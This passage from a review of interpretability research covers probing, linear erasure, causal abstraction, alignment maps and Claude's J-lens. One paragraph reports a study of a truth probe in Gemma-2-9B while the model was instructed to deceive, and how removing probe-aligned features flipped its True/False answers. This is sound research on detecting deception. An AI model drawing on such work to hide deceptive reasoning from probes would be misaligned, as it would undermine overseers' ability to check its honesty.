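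Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered for predicting words. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a property can be easy to decode and still be unnecessary at that point in the network.

### Exact linear erasure

INLP can delete hundreds of directions because each new probe finds only some of the information that remains. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a property in one step. The formula relies on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation.

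If all classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor with a convex loss can do no better than making the same prediction every time. Convexity means that its average loss on a class is at least the loss for its average prediction on that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class's average activation, which is the same for every class. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor trained with cross-entropy can lower its loss by giving some weight to the difference.

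To erase a property, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. The formula is

erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which they vary with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits (with a constant added) that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. With k labels, it removes at most k − 1 directions. For the 12 parts of speech, it would remove at most 11, compared with the 264 that INLP removed.

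The erasure is exact only for linear readers, as the exclusive-or example shows. The exclusive-or is 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs average (½, ½), so the formula leaves the activations unchanged, and a later layer can still compute the exclusive-or from them. Because nothing was removed, unchanged behaviour would not be evidence that the network doesn't use the exclusive-or.

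Some linear rules can also still predict an erased property better than chance, because the theorem covers convex penalties, not accuracy. The best linear rule for exclusive-or is still right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which depends only on ranking. It also distinguishes erasing a property across a whole dataset from erasing it within each group that matters for a task. For example, when x1 = 0, exclusive-or equals x2, which a linear probe can read perfectly.

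A later layer can make erased content linearly readable again if some non-linear trace of it remains. *LEACE* therefore also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn.

### Removing too little or too much

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Canby and colleagues for two requirements. A removal should be complete, leaving none of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated content intact. ("Selective" means something different when applied to probes.) If the removal is incomplete, content that the network uses can look unused. Damage to unrelated content can make the removed property look important even when the network doesn't use it.

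The two requirements also conflict, because deleting more directions makes the property less likely to survive but also makes it more likely that other content is lost. INLP removed 738 directions for grammatical relations, which is an extreme case.

It is easier to check that removal is complete when the content is compact. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three small language models choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound ("an hour" but "a university"). They trained a linear probe on the embeddings of words whose spelling matches their sound, and it correctly classified 95% to 100% of exceptions such as "hour".

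After Kim and Lee deleted the probe's direction, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance in cross-validation. Linear probes still got 73% of the exceptions right in one model, but that test had only 41 words. Kim and Lee then created new tokens that differed only along this direction. Moving a token from the consonant end to the vowel end shifted all three models from "a" towards "an". The direction therefore influences the choice of article, and it seems to hold most or all of the relevant information in the embeddings.

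### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what a removal has to achieve before it supports a claim about representation. The paper proposes three criteria for saying that a set of activations represents a property:

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
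| Use | The network uses this information for its task | Making the property harder to read, while leaving other content alone, worsens the output in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property | Correcting the property in such a case improves the output |

The second test is hard to carry out because researchers don't know how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The edit must make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Nobody can train all these probes, so experiments only approximate the test, and checking more probes and properties makes their evidence stronger.

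The output must also get worse in a way that fits the removed property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it used the subject's number, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead continued with "was" 99% of the time, its score might also drop, but this would not suggest that it had lost the number information, since "was" is still singular.

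The third criterion distinguishes a representation that is wrong about a property from one that carries no information about it. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can edit the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation. Removing the part-of-speech information would not test that explanation.

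INLP falls short of the second test in two ways. It considers only linear probes, and it makes them as uncertain as possible when a smaller change would be enough, which increases the risk of altering other properties. Harding suggests adjusting the activation in small steps instead, penalizing any change in the predictions for other properties.

### Brackets: a task with a known solution

A removal experiment is easier to judge when researchers know which variables solve the task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open (the top of the stack), but not the depth, which is the number of open brackets. In ([{}]), the depth after each bracket is 1,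 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

In the main model, a linear probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. A probe for distance, meaning how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure, reached 0.35. Removing depth had almost no effect on the model's accuracy at closing brackets opened at least ten positions earlier. The results for distance were similar, as long as the researchers removed only a few directions:

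| Directions removed | Fall in accuracy, distance directions | Fall in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

By contrast, the models depended heavily on attention to the top of the stack. At a closing bracket, the second layer directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. In models trained on harder versions of the task, blocking this connection lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

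This is good evidence that the models need the connection, but they may still use depth and distance somewhere in the network. The comparison uses two different kinds of intervention. A linear probe could also identify the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, and removing the direction it used had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. The probes also read the output of the last layer, after attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing content there may be too late.

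Another experiment supports this explanation. When Sharma and colleagues removed directions identified by a probe from the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, attention to the top of the stack fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. The same kind of content can therefore be needed for one computation and unused afterwards.

### Larger language models

Differences between models in decoding accuracy also don't always match differences in causal effect. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each larger category, they found a direction in the activations of its members and measured how often these directions identified the correct category. Then they tried to change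 the model's answer, for example by subtracting the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. They counted the edit as successful if Germany became more probable than France.

Averaged over the five domains, the results were:

| Model | Correct category decoded | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% |
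| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% |

Decoding was about equally accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, but the edits worked much more often in the Llama model. Decoding accuracy and edit success differed most for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where decoding was 80% accurate but only 12% of edits succeeded. Directions learned in one domain could often decode categories in another, but were much worse at changing the model's answers there.

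Sakata and colleagues tested only facts that the models had answered correctly, so Qwen3 14B must have some way of using information about these categories. The low success rates probably mean that the directions capture this information in a form that the model mostly does not use.

Even when a probe's direction affects a network's behaviour, some of the information the probe reads can have no effect on it. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to judge factual statements "True" or "False" after being instructed to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which are learned directions whose weighted sum approximates an activation.

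They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature's strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then subtracted different groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

- Features high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features removed, and 27% with 54 removed.
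- Features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%.
- Random features flipped 1%.

Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from the model breaking down. The gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features versus 8.5% for probe-only ones when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

The shared features were chosen partly because the model was sensitive to them, so some advantage is unsurprising. But removing the 16 features to which the model was most sensitive flipped only 5% of answers, so combining the rankings was more informative than using either one alone. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18%, so the model depends on this direction, even though many of the features that best match it have little effect.

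The same question arises for the parts of a network that do the computing. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) looked for the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that handle temporal horizon, meaning whether a sentence concerns the near or distant future. In seven language models, they compared sentences such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" with versions ending "in five years".

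Probes on the residual stream distinguished the two kinds of sentence with about 99% accuracy. The researchers then made two rankings of the heads, one by how well a probe could decode the horizon from each head's output, and one by how much the model's output changed when they replaced the head's activation with one from the other kind of sentence. In six of the seven models, no head was in the top ten of both rankings, and in the seventh, only one was.

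A typical head already allowed 93% to 98% accuracy, which makes this result less surprising. When nearly every head encodes the horizon, small differences in accuracy may not indicate which heads matter. Different tests of causal effect also gave different rankings. In Qwen3-14B, the rankings by replacement and by removal had a correlation of only 0.23. Pythia-12B was a partial exception to the main finding, because its best-encoding heads overlapped substantially with the causally important ones under a lenient threshold for importance.

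### When removal changes nothing

If removing part of an activation has no effect, the network did not need that part to produce the measured behaviour on those inputs. It may still use the property, for example because it stores the property more than once. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact twice, as s1 and s2, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, and answers according to the sign of s1 + s2. Deleting either copy alone leaves the sign unchanged, so neither removal has an effect. Deleting both makes the sum zero, and the network can no longer answer.

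INLP and exact linear erasure delete everything a linear probe can find in an activation, so they would remove both copies if both were in the same activation. They would miss a copy at another token position or one that a later layer recomputes.

Sharma and colleagues found redundancy when they trained transformers to match verbs with their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer also carried some of the information, so accuracy fell sharply only when they blocked this attention in both layers. If they had studied only that run and blocked only the second layer, they could have concluded that this attention was unimportant.

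Redundancy may be more of a problem in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the correlation between Gupta and Shenk's two causal rankings fell from 0.56 in the smallest model to 0.23 in the largest. They note that this would make sense if larger models spread computation across more heads that can partly replace one another.

Several checks can make a null result more convincing. Non-linear probes can test for traces of the property after the removal, and probes on later layers can show whether the network has restored it. Removing the property from every layer and token position guards against copies elsewhere in the network. Harding also suggests checking how an edit changes the next layer's provisional prediction, because later layers may compensate before the final output. If the property stays undecodable and the behaviour still does not change, the network probably does not need it for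 that task.

A large effect may not show that the network uses the deleted content, because deletion can produce activations that the network would never produce by itself. These unusual activations may disrupt the later layers and worsen the output, whatever content was deleted. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by replacing the content with its value from another real input.

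## Swapping content between inputs, and the limits of that test

Researchers can predict exactly how the output should change when they swap in content from another input, whereas deleting content usually lets them predict only that the output will get worse. If a network reaches its answer through some intermediate fact, and a researcher replaces that fact with its value from a different input, the network should give the answer that follows from the new value. The percentage of swaps that turn out as predicted depends partly on how far the network uses the fact, but also on how much freedom the researcher has in choosing what to swap, and with unlimited freedom almost any network can score 100%.

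### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, compares a network with a simple algorithm, written as a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value and leaving all the other rules unchanged. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables has a counterpart in the network's activations, and interventions on either one have matching effects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) was an early application of this theory to neural networks.

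Most tests use interchange interventions, which involve two inputs, a base and a source. In the definition from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the model processes the base, except that the chosen variables take the values they would have if the source were the input. The match is perfect if, for every base and source,

network's answer to the base, with the counterpart from the source = algorithm's answer to the base, with the variable from the source

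A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. Given four items a, b, c and d, the task is to decide whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. Psychologists use similar tasks to test abstract thinking in children and animals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the obvious algorithm, which works out whether a equals b, works out whether c equals d, and compares the two results.

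They also give a hand-built network for the task. In a simplified version, each item is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b − a), h3 = ReLU(c − d), h4 = ReLU(d − c)

If a equals b, then h1 and h2 are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The neurons h3 and h4 do the same for c and d. The later layers compute y = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)|, and the network answers yes if y is 0.

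| Run | a, b, c, d | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the base, a equals b but c does not equal d. In the source, a does not equal b. If we give the algorithm the source's value for "a equals b", neither pair matches, so it predicts yes. The network also answers yes when we copy h1 and h2 from the source. Its original answers to the base and the source were both no, so h1 and h2 can't simply encode the source's final answer.

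### What the score means

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs.

| Neurons copied from the source | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 256 | 100% |
| h1 only | 168 | 66% |
| None | 128 | 50% |

Copying nothing scores 50%, because in half of the pairs the base and source agree on whether a equals b, so the answer should stay the same. Copying h1 alone does somewhat better, because it transfers the difference when a is 1 and b is 0, but misses it when a is 0 and b is 1.

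*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to quantify how closely an algorithm approximates a network. The accuracy is a natural measure of how far a network implements a variable, because it is 100% when the network behaves as the algorithm predicts under every swap and falls with each failure. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it also measures an effect on behaviour.

A score of 80% means the network gave the predicted answer in four out of five swaps. In this task, it could get that score with 100% on the swaps that should change nothing and only 60% on the swaps that change the variable. The score also doesn't show why swaps failed. The researcher may have found only part of the counterpart, as with h1, or the network may use the variable for some inputs and a shortcut for others.

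A third possibility is that the network follows a different algorithm that usually gives the same answers. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that treats one pair of different items as the same. We could describe it as implementing the simple algorithm imperfectly and misrepresenting that pair, or as perfectly implementing a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may explain more, for example if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

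### Learning where to swap

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Suppose two neurons store the variables p and q as

n1 = 0.6p − 0.8q, n2 = 0.8p + 0.6q

If the base has p = 0 and q = 1, its activation is (−0.8, 0.6). If the source has p = 1 and q = 0, its activation is (0.6, 0.8). Copying n1 from the source into the base gives (0.6, 0.6), which stands for p = 0.84 and q = −0.12, so both variables are wrong. If we instead rotate the axes to read p as 0.6n1 + 0.8n2 and q as 0.6n2 − 0.8n1, we can copy p alone and rotate back. This gives (−0.2, 1.4), the correct activation for p = 1 and q = 1.

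Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such a rotation from examples:

1. The researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates to swap, k.
2. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the later layers.
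3. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network itself stays frozen.
4. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Only the k swapped directions matter, so the version of the method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Llama, learns just those. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

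The original experiments found perfect matches for simple equality and for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "dog" implies "animal"). The equality representation could not be broken down into representations of the individual items, but the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A layer could therefore get a perfect score for entailment even if it stored only the two words and later layers did the comparison.

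### When the map does the work

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. Causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, and no rotation can separate the symbols in codes such as the onion code, so allowing more flexible maps seems reasonable. However, these maps can do some of the algorithm's computation themselves.

Geiger and colleagues show how with an example circuit for hierarchical equality that stores two bits. One bit, s, is 1 if a equals b. The other, t, is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four items. The circuit never computes whether c equals d. But if the map keeps s and replaces t with a new bit r, which is 1 if s and t are the same and 0 if they differ, then r is 1 exactly when c equals d.

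In the base from the earlier example, s = 1 and t = 0, so r = 0. If we copy s = 0 from the source, the new coordinates are s = 0 and r = 0. Because s and r are now equal, mapping back gives t = 1, and the circuit outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the algorithm scores 100% even though it includes a step the circuit never performs. The map performs that step instead. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

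The bit r is the opposite of the exclusive-or of s and t, so no linear map can compute it from them. This circuit therefore does not make "c equals d" explicit by the standard of a linear reader.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. With unrestricted alignment maps, any network perfectly matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

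- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in order, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to assign each variable in the algorithm to its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
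- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two stages. The first stage covers activations that occur without any swap at that layer. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can ensure that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input, so one can look up the value of any variable in the algorithm from that coordinate alone.

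The second stage covers the new combinations of serial numbers that arise when content is swapped between inputs. Each combination determines which answer the algorithm would give. By the third assumption, and because small changes to an activation change the output only slightly, uncountably many activations make the network give that answer. The map sends the combination to one of these activations that is not yet in use. The later layers then produce the right answer, but only because the map has already computed it.

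The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, where each item was a list of four numbers, and compared rotations with a flexible map made from an invertible neural network. Accuracy for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was close to perfect in every layer with the flexible map. A researcher using only rotations might therefore conclude that the third layer no longer holds the two comparisons separately, even though the flexible map would show no difference between layers.

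The flexible map also failed on another algorithm, which just copies the first item and does everything else in the final step. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm, but accuracy stayed around 50%. The map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, presumably by memorising them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. The map described in the proof may therefore be far too complicated to learn in practice.

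### Matches in untrained networks

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found good matches in untrained, randomly initialised networks. On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, so a score of 80% can come entirely from the map.

They found the same with language models on indirect object identification. A typical prompt says that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to all four before the models had any training.

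They repeated the test on the largest model at several points in training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Match with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Flexible, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect later in training |
| Flexible, 4 layers | Near-perfect except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| Flexible, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, including before training |

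The eight-layer map gives nearly the same score for a model that can do the task and one that can't. The complexity of the simplest map that works is more informative, because it falls as training proceeds. This suggests grading a variable by how complex a map must be to reach a given accuracy, much as researchers use adjusted probes to grade content by how much the probe has to learn.

A further experiment supports this idea, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The task was to decide whether c equals d and at least one of two other pairs also matches. One algorithm checks "a equals b and c equals d", checks "c equals d and e equals f", and answers yes if either is true. The other checks "c equals d" separately from "a equals b or e equals f". Sutter and colleagues trained networks to store the intermediate results of one algorithm in particular neurons, then tested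 for both:

| Algorithm the network learned | Rotation, learned algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" checks | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| Separate "c equals d" check | About 100% | About 65% | Both about 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, and flexible maps did not. However, the networks had learned to store the variables in separate neurons, which makes the test easy for a rotation. The experiment doesn't show that rotations would identify the right algorithm if a network used a non-linear code.

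Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A test that allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but one that allows any map is meaningless, and there is no principled place to stop in between. They compare this to the dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which also never produced an agreed limit. A complexity grade has another weakness. If a network started with a simple code for a variable and later changed to a non-linear one, the grade would get worse even though the network still used the variable. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their networks but did not confirm it.

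### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but disagree about what follows from it. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, and they allow that class to include every map. In principle, even a very complicated map lets a researcher control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and they consider this enough for a minimal notion of implementation. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

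They think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell up from down, we should expect the child to solve the task with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too broad. An algorithm read into a network by a contrived map offers little basis for such predictions, because the map is not connected to how the network handles new inputs.

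One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments fits this reply well. In their main tests on indirect object identification, the same names could appear in the sentences used to train the map and those used to test it. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on the map learning particular names.

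Testing on new kinds of input is probably the best available protection against overly powerful maps. It doesn't require researchers to decide in advance how the network encodes a variable, though they still have to choose which new inputs are a fair test. The reply also changes what interchange accuracy measures. It was meant to measure whether a network implements a variable, but on this view almost every network that solves the task does, so the score measures how useful it is to describe the network that way.

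In practice, most researchers still use linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though methods that search only for linear codes would be unlikely to find one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation more strictly, requiring linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector.

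### Linear maps can fail too

Restricting maps to linear ones solves only part of the problem, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add a neuron g that records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1) but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Suppose another direction, n, controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are".

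A linear map can use g and n − g as its coordinates. For a sentence about one man, g = −1 and n = −1, so n − g = 0. If we copy g = +1 from a sentence about one woman and leave the other coordinate at 0, mapping back gives n = +1, and the model outputs "are". The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It makes the model look as if it uses gender to choose the verb.

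They prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if the two kinds of input are far enough apart compared with the variation within each kind. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activation and then apply any invertible linear function to two of the coordinates. With them, they made gender appear to control the verb in Pythia-1B, a real model without an added neuron.

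The same thing happened with a variable more plausible than gender as a basis for choosing verbs: the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that produced the predicted changes. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions involved. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting random pairs of directions. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result suggests that the model does not need these directions to add.

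They also propose a geometric check, in which they moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. For both parasite features, the direction that distinguished the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could line up, and unaltered inputs already lay in the region that produced their usual verb. Right angles are a warning sign, but a parasite feature can exist without them, so the check alone can't rule one out. Removal experiments remain a useful second test, because a successful swap shows only that a direction can control the output.

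## Content a language model can report and put to new uses

One way to test whether a language model represents content explicitly is to check whether the model can answer questions about what it has computed and apply an intermediate result to a new problem. This test fits the philosophical view that explicit content is easy to access and can be used in many ways. It also avoids a weakness of probes, which may decode content that the model itself cannot read. In recent experiments, some of the content that guides a model's behaviour fails this test, as does some content that a simple probe can decode.

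### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for content that Claude, Anthropic's language model, is disposed to put into words. Suppose we make a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes this effect is roughly linear, so a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers averaged these matrices:

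J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. In a single passage, an activation may affect the output for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging leaves mainly what the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, either immediately or later.

To turn an activation h into words, the method multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own output step:

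lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W_U scores every token in the vocabulary, which produces a ranked list of tokens. For example, when Claude processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats every layer as the last. It gives similar results in late layers but mostly noise in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to show the answer too early and miss the steps that lead to it.

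Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. To swap two concepts, the researchers calculate how much of each token's vector the activation contains and exchange the two amounts. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2), which is 3 times "spider" plus 0.5 times "ant" plus (0, 0, 2). Exchanging the 3 and the 0.5 gives (2.3, 2.4, 2). The last number stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

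The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of unlimited J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only the activations that a few of these vectors, usually 25 or fewer, can produce when added together in nonnegative amounts. The J-space part of any activation is the nearest such mixture, and the rest is a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

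### Reports and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This is largely expected, because the lens is built from effects on the model's words. It is harder to tell whether Claude could report the same concept from the rest of its activation.

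To test this, they needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. They then made swaps using either this part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. A swap counted as successful if the new concept became one of the five likeliest answers.

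They ran a similar test on 90 two-hop questions, like the spider question, in which the model must first work out an unstated fact. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, and a swap counted as successful only if it made the answer implied by the new fact the most likely.

| What they swapped | Successful reports | Successful two-hop answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
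| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect on two-hop answers then disappeared. Because the report experiment scaled the two parts equally, its figures compare how effective they are at the same strength, not how much each contributes at its natural strength.

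In the two-hop experiments, swapping the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude uses the fact before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked because the vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", in which case swapping spiders for ants would partly swap the answers directly. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens likewise showed intermediate results before the answer, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively later layers.

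If a model can put a concept to many uses, swapping that concept for another should change its answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. They tested 16 such functions, with 12 swaps for each, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of the 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector, so either the model was not using the J-space for that concept or the vector poorly matched the model's representation of it.

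### The same fact, with and without the J-space

Two further experiments compared tasks that depend on the same information. In the first, Claude read a passage whose language was obvious but never stated. The researchers then swapped that language for another across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage, with Spanish swapped for French:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
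|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in this language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the report and inference tasks changed on essentially every trial, while the model's continuations and its detection of a change of language were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there did not show that the model was using it for the task at hand.

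The second experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage, a model has to keep track of how many characters are in a line so that it can break the next one in the right place. The researchers compared this with asking for the length directly and with asking for the first letter of the length when written as a word. For one passage, they replaced every number from 40 to 49 in the J-space with the corresponding number from 60 to 69:

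| Task | Original result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Line breaks at about the right width | No change |
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | F | S |

The numbers almost never appeared in the lens while Claude continued the text. They appeared when it had to state the line length, and even more often when it had to find the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that task. The results were similar across eleven passages. Information about line length was therefore available in the network throughout, but the model put it into the J-space only when the question required it.

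The same information can therefore be more explicit for some steps in a model than for others. The steps that choose where to break a line could already use the length, but the steps that answer questions about it could use it only once it was in the J-space. The number of passages is small, but this contrast is more informative than a failed swap alone, because the same swap changed the answers to other questions.

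Instructions also affect the J-space when Claude has no question to answer about the text. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the output. A concept appeared in the J-space less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

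### Removing the whole J-space

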